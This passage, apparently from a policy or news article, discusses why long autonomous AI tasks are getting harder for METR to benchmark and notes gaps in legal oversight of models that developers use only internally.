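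Autonomy is becoming harder to test as models improve. To measure a 27-hour task, METR ideally needs several professionals to spend more than three working days each on it. If time horizons keep growing at the present pace, equivalent tasks a year later would take a person about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. METR would then have to estimate more of the human completion times, split tasks into parts or rely more on expert judgement, each of which makes the result less certain.

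Claims that AI is speeding up a company's own research are even harder to check. The June order doesn't cover them, and it isn't clear how far the EU's powers extend to a model that a developer uses only internally. If a developer refuses a review like METR's, no American agency or outside auditor currently has a clear legal right to see the developer's records.
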